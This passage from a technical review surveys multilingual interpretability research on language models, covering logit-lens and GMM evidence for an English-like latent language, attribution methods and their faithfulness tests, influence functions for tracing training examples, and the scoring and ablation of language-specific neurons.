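The repetition prompts complicate the account because English and Chinese rose together on them. In most other languages English still rose first, even though the model only had to copy a word. The researchers suggest that the detour through English shrinks when the target word has its own token, which was true of every Chinese word but only 13% of the Russian ones. Their Estonian test doesn't fit this well, since only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet on repetition prompts Estonian overtook English in the middle layers, much as Chinese did. On the Estonian cloze prompts, the smallest Llama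 2 never ended on the right answer, so they provide little evidence of how it would reach one. Mistral-7B, from another developer, behaved like Llama 2 on the Chinese prompts.

### Ordinary text

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, used natural text instead of word lists. They ran 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages through Llama 3 and compared the probabilities the lens gave to the next Chinese token and to its English translation. In early layers, neither probability was above chance. From layer 17 to layer 31, the English token was clearly more probable.

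They also estimated the latent language without choosing an answer in advance. From a large web corpus, they calculated how likely each token is to come from each language, and then weighted these figures by the lens's probabilities:

P(language | h) ∝ Σ_v P(language | v) P_lens(v | h)

On this measure, English led in the middle layers of Llama 2 and Llama 3 when they processed Chinese. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, Chinese led in the middle layers even on English text. This is good evidence that the lean toward one language comes from the training data rather than from something special about English. The effect also appears in arithmetic. When Llama 3 completed a sum such as "8=5+", the English word for the missing number and the numeral itself had similar probabilities until about layer 25.

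BLOOM, with its more even training mix, had no clear latent language, and its top words in the middle layers were mostly symbols without obvious meaning. Translations of the same sentence still had more similar states than unrelated sentences did, especially in the middle layers. Given the trouble Belrose and colleagues had with BLOOM, the symbols may reflect a failure of the lens. The similarity result doesn't depend on decoding states into words, and it shows that a model can represent translations similarly without its states resembling the words of any one language.

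Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied whole generated sentences in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed English words before "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun), but not before "du" or "le". They also had each of four models generate 720 sentences, and counted a word as routed through English if its English equivalent appeared among the words decoded from the layers. For Mandarin, the share was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya-23 35B, which its developer trained for 23 languages.

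Nouns and verbs went through English far more often than articles, prepositions and conjunctions, at least in Llama and Aya. This finding adds to the single-word experiments, which used mostly nouns. The measure may explain some of the difference, because a word such as "du" has no single-word English equivalent to look for. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as Dutch and English "water", inflate the counts, so Schut and colleagues marked them separately.

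"Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?" concludes that models make their main choices of meaning in a space close to English, and presents this as a disagreement with Wendler and colleagues, who favour a concept space common to all languages. Its main evidence is that steering vectors computed from English sentences changed the topic of French, German, Dutch and Mandarin output more effectively than vectors computed in the output language. The paper argues that vectors from every language should work equally well if the space were universal. But a model trained mostly on English may also represent topics more cleanly in English, which would give better vectors whether the shared space is English-like or universal. Wendler's team already expected the concept space to lie closer to English, so the two views differ less than the dispute suggests.

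### Other languages and other scripts

If the lean toward English comes from the training mix, a more balanced model should show other languages too. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) compared Aya-23-8B with Llama 3.1 8B and a Llama 2 model further trained on Chinese. They tracked 13 languages through 54 word-translation tasks. In Llama, English dominated until the last layers. In Aya, English was still the strongest, but several other languages had noticeable probability between layers 20 and 27, including Japanese when the task was to translate English into Chinese.

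The Japanese signal has to be interpreted with some care because Japanese and Chinese share many characters. Trinley and colleagues used a word list designed to limit this overlap. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) applied the logit lens to a model trained to reason in Japanese and reported only whether tokens were English or non-English, because single tokens often can't distinguish Japanese from Chinese.

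Trinley also found that being the task's output language significantly affected the probability curves of 12 of the 13 languages, while being the input language significantly affected only 7. This makes sense because the lens decodes every state as a prediction of the next word. It also weakens one of the study's comparisons. Chinese dominated most layers of the Chinese-trained model when it translated English into Chinese, but Chinese was also the language the model had to produce.

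Sometimes the lens shows pieces of the output word spelled in Latin letters, rather than words in English or another obvious pivot language. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, had models transliterate words from one script to another. When Llama 2 13B rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger", "kaduva", in the Devanagari script used for Hindi, the lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va" in Latin letters from about layer 20, before the Devanagari characters. The researchers then measured the share of generation steps at which a Latin-script piece of the word ranked first with a probability above 0.1. Such pieces appeared in the last ten layers of Llama 3.1 8B whether the target script was Arabic, Telugu, Devanagari, Cyrillic or Greek.

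Some of the apparent preference for English could therefore be a preference for Latin letters. That can't explain why "flower" appears before "花", but it matters for measures that only classify tokens by language or script. Tokenisation also complicates the readings, because Llama 3's vocabulary splits Devanagari characters into bytes, which the lens displays as fragments, while a Latin-script version of the text stays readable. Gurgurov and colleagues used the older Llama 2 for their illustration for this reason.

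They also tried to change the output script. Adding the average difference between native-script and romanised states to every layer usually switched it and mostly preserved the meaning. They then copied the outputs of five late attention heads from a run on Devanagari Hindi into a run on romanised Hindi. This switched the output to Devanagari in 36% of cases when they did it only for the first new token, and in all cases when they continued for later tokens. No small set of heads stood out for the opposite switch. Latin script therefore seems to be something of a default, which a few heads override. But these heads act on the script of the output, so the experiment doesn't establish that the middle layers hold Latin-script words.

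### Three readings of the same states

All of these studies infer a latent language from decoded words. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* compares two methods that decode words, the raw logit lens and a tuned lens, with a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), which decodes no words. The researchers applied all three to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The models range from GPT-2 and Llama 2 to Apertus, and most have 7 to 9 billion weights.

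To build the GMM, they ran up to 100 training prompts per language through a model and recorded the states at each layer. They then described each language's states by a mean μ and a spread Σ. Given a new state h, the estimated probability of language k is

q(k) = N(h; μ_k, Σ_k) / Σ_j N(h; μ_j, Σ_j)

where N is the density of a normal distribution and the sum in the denominator covers all candidate languages. A state counts as Turkish if it lies where states from Turkish text usually lie. For the two lenses, the researchers used Start(w) when they knew the answer. On ordinary prompts they generated short continuations from the intermediate layer and gave these to a language classifier.

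They began with copying, cloze and translation prompts similar to Wendler's. In translation between languages other than English, English competed strongly in Llama 2, less in Aya-23 and least in Apertus. Copying gave sharper results than cloze in all three models, presumably because the prompt already contained the word.

The probes gave different results on open-ended questions in ten languages other than English. The raw lens gave English a large share in many models, larger than in the tests with known answers. The tuned lens shifted most of this share to the prompt's language. The GMM also gave more weight to the prompt's language than to English, and it differed most from the raw lens between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the layers. The difference was clear in Llama 3.1, where the raw lens still gave English a lot of weight at a depth where the GMM already gave more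 to the prompt's language.

The GMM also placed the mixing of languages earlier in the network. The table gives its results for three models, ordered by accuracy on INCLUDE, a multilingual test the researchers used as a rough measure of how multilingual each model is. The share in the third column is the probability of the leading language.

| Model | Accuracy on INCLUDE | Share of the leading language, by GMM | Where the GMM departs from the prompt's language |
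|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.7% | Drops near the first layers, recovers in middle to late ones | Towards English and other languages |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | Drops near the first layers, recovers in middle to late ones | Towards English, for a limited stretch of layers |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | Low until it rises in late layers | Almost only towards languages other than English |

The lens readings generally changed much later. The GMM doesn't find early mixing in every model. In OLMo-2, a mostly English model, one language kept a high share in nearly all layers. A shift away from the prompt's language also doesn't have to mean that the model is using a pivot language in the ordinary sense. In Apertus, the GMM sometimes gave the most weight to a language that had no part in the task, and it would be odd to conclude that the model was translating through it.

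When the researchers followed OLMo-2 and Apertus from about 210 billion training tokens to about 4 trillion, the GMM and the raw lens rarely gave the same leading language at any stage. In OLMo-2, the GMM separated the languages clearly from the first checkpoint, while the lens's estimates took the first 20–30% of training to settle. In Apertus, both methods' estimates changed sharply between 20% and 40% of training. Later instruction tuning, which often uses less multilingual data, hardly moved the estimates towards English, although the researchers had expected it to.

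The study's results make it hard to treat the probes as interchangeable. They can't establish which probe comes closest to the model's computation, because the study made no interventions and there is no known true answer to compare the estimates with.

### Why the probes disagree

A small invented example reproduces most of the pattern. Suppose a model is reading Turkish and the next word is "çiçek" (flower). Its middle state is (5, 3, 0). The first coordinate marks Turkish input and is 0 for English input, the second holds the concept of a flower, and the third makes Turkish words more likely as output. The output vector for "flower" is (0, 4, 0) and the one for "çiçek" is (0, 3, 2). Leaving out the normalisation step, the logit lens gives

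- "flower": 4 × 3 = 12
- "çiçek": 3 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 9

and so English wins by 95% to 5%. The lens ignores the first coordinate, because neither output vector uses it.

A GMM gives the opposite result. The concept coordinate averages out over many sentences, so the Turkish mean is (5, 0, 0) and the English mean is (0, 0, 0). With a spread of 1 in every direction, the GMM classifies the state as almost certainly Turkish. Suppose another layer shrinks the Turkish marker from 5 to 0.5. The means nearly coincide, and the GMM gives Turkish only 53%, which suggests mixing, while the logit lens still gives English 95%.

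The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output. In training text, a state with the Turkish marker nearly always leads to a Turkish word, so the correction can learn to copy the first coordinate into the third. The state then becomes (5, 3, 5), and "çiçek" scores 19 against 12 for "flower". The tuned lens has used real information in the state, but it has also done part of the computation that the later layers would have done.

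Each bias that *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* reports has a plausible source of this kind. The raw lens gives more English because, as Wendler and colleagues proposed, concept directions lie closer to English output vectors. Its tendency to favour certain words regardless of the text may add to this, which one could check by averaging its output over unrelated texts and seeing how much English remains. The tuned lens leans towards the output language because the researchers trained it to predict the model's output. They fitted it on ordinary web text in 27 languages, where the next word is usually in the same language as the words before it, so on most prompts it will lean towards the input language as well.

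The GMM learns where states usually fall for text in each language, which biases its answer towards the input language. Anything that correlates with a language, such as its script or how the tokeniser splits it, can help separate the clusters. The researchers found similar results for science and humanities questions, which makes subject matter an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out script. A GMM also has to divide all its probability among the candidate languages, so it will still rank one highest when a state belongs to no language in particular.

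### Missing words in early layers

A lens result shows that certain words can be decoded from a state with a particular projection and set of candidate answers. Changing either can change the apparent latent language even if the model doesn't change. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, raising the number of candidates from 9 to 21 generally lowered the leading language's share and made departures from the prompt's language more common. Wendler and colleagues' charts show only English and the target language, so a third language wouldn't have appeared on them even if it had a fair amount of probability.

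This matters most in the early layers, where the logit lens usually finds no meaningful words in any language. The model may already hold the meaning there, but in coordinates that the output matrix doesn't use, as with the Turkish marker in the example, or in coordinates that later layers will rotate. The tuned lens succeeds below layer 21 of GPT-Neo, which shows that the raw lens can miss usable information in earlier layers. In Llama 2, too, the GMM's estimates changed substantially near the first layers, where Wendler and colleagues' lens showed a nearly uniform distribution.

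Early layers also seem to be largely involved in joining the pieces of split words and collecting context. A state there can represent "fleur" without yet favouring any word to follow it, and the lens shows only which next word a state favours. If a language's words are split into bytes, there may be no single token that could reveal the word, even in a later layer. To test whether an early state already holds the concept of a flower, a researcher could train a probe for it on that layer, or copy the state into another run and see whether the output changes.

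## Attributing an output to input words and training examples

With attribution methods, researchers start from an output and work back to what produced it, either in the prompt or in the training data. For the prompt "La neige est", they could define the output as

F = logit("blanche") − logit("blanc")

and calculate how much each input token contributed to F. If the model uses the noun's gender, "neige" should get a high score.

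### Three ways to score input tokens

Gradient methods measure how F responds to small changes in a token's embedding. A plain gradient can miss an input that matters. If F = min(x, 1) and x = 3, the gradient is zero, although lowering x to zero would lower F from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, average the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′, usually all zeros, to the real input x. For coordinate k of token t,

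IG_tk = (x_tk − x′_tk) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_tk dα

In the small example, the gradient is 1 along the first third of the path and 0 after that, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1. The scores of all tokens and coordinates add up to F(x) − F(x′). Researchers approximate the integral using a limited number of points on the path, most of which don't match the embedding of any word.

Perturbation methods change the input and run the model again. The simplest is occlusion:

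a_t = F(x) − F(x without t)

This is a real intervention, but it measures the effect of one token when all the others are present. "La" is also feminine, so "blanche" might stay well ahead of "blanc" without "neige", and "neige" would get a low score. English has less of this redundancy. Shapley value sampling reduces the problem by adding the tokens one at a time in many random orders and averaging how much F changes when t is added. LIME, another popular method, fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the text. All of these methods run the model on strings such as "La est", which are rare in its training data.

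Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, passes F backwards through the network and divides it up at each layer. If unit j has activation a_j and feeds unit k through weight w_jk, then

R_j = Σ_k [a_j w_jk / Σ_i a_i w_ik] R_k

The conservation rule is that every layer's relevance has the same total:

Σ_j R_j = Σ_k R_k = F(x)

For example, a unit with relevance 8 whose two inputs contributed 3 and 1 passes back 6 and 2. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, it would pass back 240 and −232. Researchers therefore usually add a small constant to the denominator, after which conservation holds only approximately. Attention and normalisation also multiply or divide computed values by each other, which the formula doesn't cover, and a common solution is to treat the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants. Conservation fixes the total, but many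 different divisions have the same total, so it can't establish that the shares are right. (The backward pass also gives every neuron a score, which some researchers use to choose neurons for further tests.)

Attention weights are a fourth option and need no extra calculation, but Resck and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether they explain anything. A weight measures how strongly a head draws on a position, but the effect also depends on the value vector there. A weight of 0.8 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on one of length 2 adds 0.4. In later layers, the state at "neige" also contains information from "La", so attention to that position isn't attention to that word alone. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that they could often change the weights a lot without changing the prediction. Critics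 replied that a trained model might never use such weights.

### From tokens to words

Suppose an English word is one token with a score of 0.3, and its translation is four tokens with a score of 0.1 each. Summing the token scores makes the translation more important than the English word (0.4 against 0.3), while averaging them makes it less important (0.1 against 0.3).

For integrated gradients and relevance propagation, it makes sense to sum the scores of a word's pieces, because the scores divide up a fixed total. When comparing languages, it helps to use each word's fraction of that total instead of its raw sum, since F may be larger in one language. Occlusion scores don't add up this way. If the model can recognise a word from any three of its four pieces, each piece scores close to zero, even when the whole word is decisive. The researcher should then delete all four pieces together.

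Gradient methods need another aggregation step before this one, because they score each coordinate of a token's embedding. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested two ways to combine these scores, their mean and their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). They fine-tuned multilingual BERT and XLM-R, an encoder trained on 100 languages, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then scored the words in English sentences and their Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French translations, and matched the words with an alignment tool. For example, they compared the score of "8pm" with the sum of the scores of the German words "20" and "Uhr". The table gives the average rank correlation between the English scores and the matched scores from the translations, for attributions of the top predicted label.

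| Method | Mean of coordinates | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Layer activation | 0.56 | 0.70 |

Perturbation methods give one score per token and need no such choice. Occlusion had a correlation of 0.15, Shapley sampling 0.23 and LIME 0.04.

Zaman and Belinkov treat this correlation as a measure of faithfulness, reasoning that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations. The layer activation row gives reason to doubt this, because the method comes close to the top even though it scores a token by the size of its activations at one layer and ignores which label the model predicts. A method that favoured rare or long words regardless of the model's computation could do well too. The test also assumes that the model processes translations in the same way. If it processed Thai differently from English,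 a faithful method should give different attribution scores. Averaged over all methods, the correlation was 0.14 for Thai and 0.41 for Spanish. The lower figure for Thai could reflect worse explanations, worse alignment or different processing.

### Deletion tests

The standard faithfulness tests come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. A researcher takes the highest-scoring tokens as the rationale r and computes

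comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without r)

sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | r alone)

where ŷ is the model's original prediction. Suppose a model gives a review a 90% probability of being positive, 40% without the word "gorgeous", and 85% when "gorgeous" is the only word left. Comprehensiveness is 0.50, which is good because the model needed the word. Sufficiency is 0.05, which is also good, because on this definition lower is better. Many studies flip the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.

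In *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zhao and Aletras (2024) used these tests to compare multilingual BERT and XLM-R with monolingual BERT and RoBERTa models. They used three classification tasks in each of five languages: English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. They tested five attribution methods: attention, attention scaled by its gradient, input × gradient, integrated gradients, and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its value on a reference input. The table shows sufficiency averaged over tasks and methods. They flipped it so that higher is better, then divided it by the result for random scores, so 1 means no better than random.

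| Language | Monolingual BERT | Multilingual BERT | Monolingual RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| Chinese | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Spanish | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| French | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.24 | 1.05 |
| Hindi | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

Multilingual BERT's explanations did better than the monolingual BERTs', while XLM-R's did worse than or about the same as the monolingual RoBERTas'. The models were about equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain these differences.

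Zhao and Aletras suggest that size is part of the reason. When they used a version of XLM-R about twice as large, the average sufficiency gap between XLM-R and the RoBERTa models grew from 0.100 to 0.186. But the comprehensiveness gap didn't grow, and multilingual BERT is also larger than its monolingual counterparts, so there is rather weak evidence for their conclusion that larger multilingual models have less faithful explanations.

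The evidence on tokenisers is better. XLM-R's tokeniser splits 26.1% of English words, while monolingual RoBERTa's splits 7.6%. Across three languages and both model families, multilingual models did worse on comprehensiveness the more their tokenisers split words compared with the monolingual ones (correlation −0.91). But the correlation is based on six points in two clusters, one per model family, so another difference between the families could explain it.

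The researchers therefore replaced XLM-R's tokeniser with French RoBERTa's, added suitable embeddings, kept the other weights, and then fine-tuned the model. On French tasks, comprehensiveness for integrated gradients rose from 1.07 to 1.44, compared with 1.67 for French RoBERTa. The swap closed at least 60% of the gap between the two models for each of the five methods.

Some of this effect may come from the test. Zhao and Aletras kept or deleted fixed shares of the tokens, usually 10%, 20% and 50%. Multilingual BERT splits the Spanish word "desagradable" (unpleasant) into "desa", "grada" and "ble", so a cut-off can fall inside the word. Spanish BERT keeps it whole. They also ran softer tests, which alter every token in proportion to its score and need no cut-off. On one of these, soft comprehensiveness, French RoBERTa, XLM-R and the adapted XLM-R all scored about 1.09 to 1.10.

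### Generative models

All of these models are encoders fine-tuned as classifiers. Few tests of this kind seem to exist for generative models in several languages. The most extensive is *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), which tested attention and gradient scores on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. It left out integrated gradients for the larger models because the method needed too much memory.

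They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, altered the rest, and measured how much of the prediction survived:

NSR = [s(kept tokens) − s(empty)] / [s(full text) − s(empty)]

Here s is the model's score for its prediction. They repeated this with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attribution method beats, so 50% is no better than chance. They altered the other tokens in two ways, by deleting them and by replacing them with tokens from other examples. The table gives win rates for attention on sentiment classification, with deletion first and replacement second.

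| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | 81% / 82% | 63% / 62% |
| German | 39% / 35% | 83% / 70% |
| Hindi | 45% / 35% | 50% / 51% |
| Chinese | 49% / 37% | 61% / 56% |
| Turkish | 73% / 70% | 79% / 82% |
| Arabic | 63% / 45% | 57% / 49% |

Attention is a fairly good guide to which input words Llama uses in French, but it is worse than random in German. For Qwen, attention does best in German when tested by deletion. In Arabic, whether attention beats chance depends on whether the test deletes words or replaces them. Even in English, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method did worse than random under deletion.

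The languages can't be ranked from this table because each has its own dataset. The French texts are film reviews, for instance, and the German ones are customer feedback from social media. When Basu and Chakraborty translated the same English sentences into both languages, GPT-2's win rate was 38% in French and 34% in German, compared with 16% and 52% on the original datasets. GPT-2's French figure also differs within the paper, from 16% in the main results to 49% in a separate test that kept the same share of tokens, so it wouldn't be safe to rely on single cells.

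Basu and Chakraborty conclude that tokenisation alone doesn't predict faithfulness. GPT-2's tokeniser expands Hindi 8.1 times relative to English, but the model's attention win rate on Hindi was still 65%. This is compatible with Zhao and Aletras's result, because they changed the tokeniser and kept the language fixed, whereas Hindi and French differ in much more than tokenisation.

These tests still require a generative model to output a label. For longer answers, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts both deletion tests by regenerating the text from part of the prompt and using a second model to judge whether the new text still implies the original sentence. Removing the evidence may change little, because the model can often write something plausible from memory. In a multilingual study, the judging model would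 also have to work equally well in every language.

### Agreement with people

Researchers also compare attributions with human rationales, the words that annotators mark as the reason for a label. Zaman and Belinkov did this for English using average precision, which is 1 if every marked word ranks above every unmarked word. Saliency, the size of the gradient, scored 0.65, occlusion 0.55 and LIME 0.41. Layer activation scored at most 0.44, although it was among the most consistent methods across translations.

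To cover more languages, the researchers ran saliency on English sentences, kept the high-scoring words as highlights, and transferred these to 14 other languages by word alignment. Annotators then checked and corrected 30 examples in each of four languages. The F1 score between the automatic and corrected highlights was 0.85 in Russian, 0.79 in English, 0.74 in Turkish and 0.68 in Arabic. Starting from the automatic highlights may have made the annotators more likely to agree with them. The Arabic score also evaluates English attributions transferred to Arabic, not which words the model used when it processed Arabic. Rationales that people mark directly in languages other than English are scarce, though *X-MuTeST* (2026) provides word-level ones for hate speech in Hindi and Telugu.

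High agreement with human annotators doesn't make an attribution faithful, because people mark the words that justify the label, and the model may have used others. Suppose a model labels a pair of sentences a contradiction whenever it finds the word "not". If annotators marked the conflicting facts instead, a faithful method that highlighted "not" would score worse than an unfaithful one that highlighted those facts. Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation (below 0.04 in absolute value) between overlap with human rationales and win rate for three models on English data. With about 400 examples per model, the study could have missed a weak correlation.

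Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, found that the two can move in opposite directions when the language of the explanation changes. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B examples from three tasks, machine-translated into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The models had to give a label, copy the input words that supported it, and explain the decision in either the input language or English. The researchers then masked the copied words and counted how often the label changed, a yes-or-no version of comprehensiveness.

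Asking Qwen to explain its answers on Hindi sentence pairs in English rather than Hindi lowered this rate (comprehensiveness) from 0.72 to 0.46, while overlap with the human rationales rose from 0.42 to 0.47. Accuracy hardly changed. Comprehensiveness fell in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, significantly in 19, and overlap rose in 16. In one Hindi example, the model's Hindi explanation copied "it was raining" and "took an umbrella", and masking both phrases changed the label. Its English explanation copied only "it was raining", and masking that phrase did not change the label.

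Shorter quotations alone could lower comprehensiveness, because the researchers then mask less text. But they would probably lower sufficiency too, yet the share of labels that survived when only the copied words remained rose in all 24 cases. The study tests words the models quoted rather than attribution scores, but it still matters for anyone who audits a model's Hindi decisions through English explanations.

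### Tracing predictions to training examples

Attribution can also go back to the training data. If a French example improves a model's predictions in Hindi, the two languages share something in the weights. The direct test is to retrain the model without that example, but nobody can afford this for every example. Influence functions estimate the result. Giving an example z a small extra weight ε in training moves the best weights by about −εH⁻¹∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The loss on a test example then changes at the rate

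dL(z_test)/dε ≈ −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A negative value means the example helps. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the change in the weights is small.

The main obstacle is the size of H, which has a row and a column for every weight. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights using an approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds the layer's part of H from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 21,504 outputs, the full part of H would have about 8 × 10¹⁵ entries, while the two smaller matrices together have fewer than 500 million.

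Grosse and colleagues used the method to study generalisation between languages, among other things. They found that influence falls to nearly zero when the order of key phrases is reversed. This could complicate comparisons between languages, since translation often changes the order of phrases.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian term, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the way influence is defined, because a change in the weights needn't produce a matching change in behaviour.

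Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023), in *How do languages influence each other?*, avoided the Hessian by using TracIn. A training step on z moves the weights against ∇L(z), so it lowers the test loss roughly in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these products over saved checkpoints:

I(z, z_test) = Σ_e ∇L(z_test, θ_e) · ∇L(z, θ_e)

where θ_e are the weights after epoch e, and positive values mean that the example helps. Examples with unusually large gradients can dominate this sum, so Choenni and colleagues replaced the dot product with cosine similarity.

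Researchers fine-tuned XLM-R separately for sentence inference, paraphrase detection and review sentiment, using 2,000 examples from each of five languages for each task. They then scored all 10,000 training examples for a task against 25 correctly classified test examples per language, and looked at the 100 most helpful training examples for each test example. As a check, they retrained the paraphrase model without those examples, and its confidence in the right answers fell.

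For one Spanish test pair, which listed the same professional societies in a different order, the three most helpful training examples were German, English and French pairs with reordered lists. In general, more of the most helpful examples came from the test language than from any other single language, but many came from other languages. Korean relied most on its own data. On the reviews, which aren't translations of each other, reliance on the test language was about 10 percentage points higher.

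When the researchers doubled one language's paraphrase data, more than half of the most helpful training examples for that language still came from the other four languages, except for Korean. Those four languages supplied two-thirds of the training data, so a model that ignored language would draw about two-thirds of its most helpful examples from them. The result rules out complete separation between languages but is consistent with a clear preference for the test language.

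Choenni and colleagues also asked whether training examples in other languages repeated the information in the test language's examples. In sentence inference, 58–62% of the helpful examples from other languages were translations of helpful examples in the test language. In paraphrase detection the figure was 31–46%, so the other languages contributed more new information. When they removed Korean from the paraphrase training data, only 5% of the examples that became most helpful were translations of the Korean ones the model had relied on before.

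This evidence overlaps with the similarity measures from earlier work on hidden states. For a single linear layer and a single token, the gradient is the product of an error signal δ and the layer's input h, so the cosine between two gradients is

cos(δ, δ′) × cos(h, h′)

Translations with similar hidden states will tend to get high influence scores, and a component that marks the language will raise the scores of examples in the same language. Retraining the model without the chosen examples provides more independent evidence of their influence.

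Choenni and colleagues studied only fine-tuning, which came after XLM-R had already learned from 100 languages. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) applies attribution to multilingual pretraining. Its method divides the loss among training examples and groups of weights so that the shares add up to the total. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) tests attribution methods against a known target. It takes 50 English maths problems, pools four translations of each, and measures how often a method picks out the four that match a given English problem. Random choice would be right 2% of the time. But a method could score well by recognising similar content, and a translation isn't necessarily the example that changed the model most.

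## Finding and testing neurons tied to a language

Researchers who want to know which parts of a model handle French usually start with the neurons in its MLP layers. They call a neuron language-specific if it meets some criterion that ties it to one language, but they don't agree on the criterion, and a neuron that meets one can easily fail another. In most studies, researchers test the highest-scoring neurons by changing their activations while the model runs. If they switch off the French neurons, the change in the model's French is the on-target effect, and the change in its Hindi, English and other languages is the off-target effect.

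### Scoring neurons by how often they fire

The usual starting point is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced. They count a neuron as firing on a token if its activation is above zero. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model and recorded p_k, the share of tokens in language k on which the neuron fired. They then rescaled these rates to sum to one and took the entropy:

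q_k = p_k / Σ_j p_j

LAPE = −Σ_k q_k log q_k

Suppose a neuron fires on 40% of French tokens, 5% of Hindi tokens and 5% of English tokens. The rates 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05 rescale to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is

0.8 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 2.30 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.64 nats

With three languages, the entropy ranges from 0, for a neuron that fires in only one language, to log 3 ≈ 1.10, for a neuron that fires equally often in all three.

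Rescaling discards the overall firing rate, so a neuron with rates of 0.004, 0.0005 and 0.0005 also scores 0.64, although it hardly ever fires. Tang and colleagues therefore took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and assigned each one to a language only if its firing rate in that language was above the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model. In Llama 2 70B that threshold was 0.515, so the example neuron wouldn't have qualified.

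A neuron can pass the threshold in several languages. In Llama 2 70B, about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons qualified, with about 34,500 language labels among them, an average of 1.5 each. French, Spanish, Indonesian, Japanese, Chinese and Vietnamese each had between 4,980 and 6,154 neurons, but English had only 836. Tang and colleagues suggest that English needs fewer neurons of its own because it dominates the model. The low English count may also result from the score, which excludes any neuron that helps with English but fires just as often on other languages.

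### Switching the neurons off

Tang and colleagues set the selected activations to zero and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability of the correct tokens. In Llama 2 7B, perplexity rose mostly in the language whose neurons they had switched off. When they ranked neurons by average activation instead of firing rate, a larger share of the increase occurred in other languages.

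They also had Llama 2 70B answer open-ended questions, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. The first row of the table gives the unchanged model's scores, and the other rows give the change from those scores.

| Neurons switched off | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (mark) | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 2.86 |
| Random | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
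| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| French | −0.61 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −1.32 | −0.06 |
| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | −1.02 |

Each language scored lowest when its own neurons were switched off, but switching off one language's neurons sometimes hurt another language about as much. Switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the Spanish score by 1.50 points and the French score by 1.62. The Vietnamese neurons lowered Vietnamese by 0.96 and Spanish by 1.02, and the Japanese neurons lowered Japanese by 1.02 and Chinese by 1.09. The small differences within these pairs mean little, since switching off random neurons changed scores by up to 0.26. Shared neurons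 probably explain part of the damage to other languages, since about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same.

With its Simplified Chinese neurons turned off, Llama 2 used a mixture of traditional characters and English in one answer to describe reaching the top of Mount Everest, and wrote parts of the mountain's Chinese name in Latin letters. It still described the climber's excitement, so in this example the model lost the form of the language more than the content.

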